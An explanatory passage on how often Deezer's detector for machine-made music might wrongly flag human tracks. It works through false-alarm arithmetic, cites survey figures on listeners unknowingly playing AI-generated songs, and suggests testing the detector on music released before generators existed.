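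The detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag human-made music, which harms musicians. If Deezer receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, 90 of those tracks would lose their place in recommendations each day.

Even a low false-alarm rate can distort a count of affected listeners. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of over 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully machine-made track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. The comparison suggests many people listen to machine-made music without knowing it.

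But suppose someone brings 1,000 human-made tracks from another service, and the detector wrongly flags one track in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent, which is higher than the figure Deezer reported. The real error rate may be much lower. Deezer could measure it by running the detector on songs released before music generators existed, since any it flagged would be mistakes.
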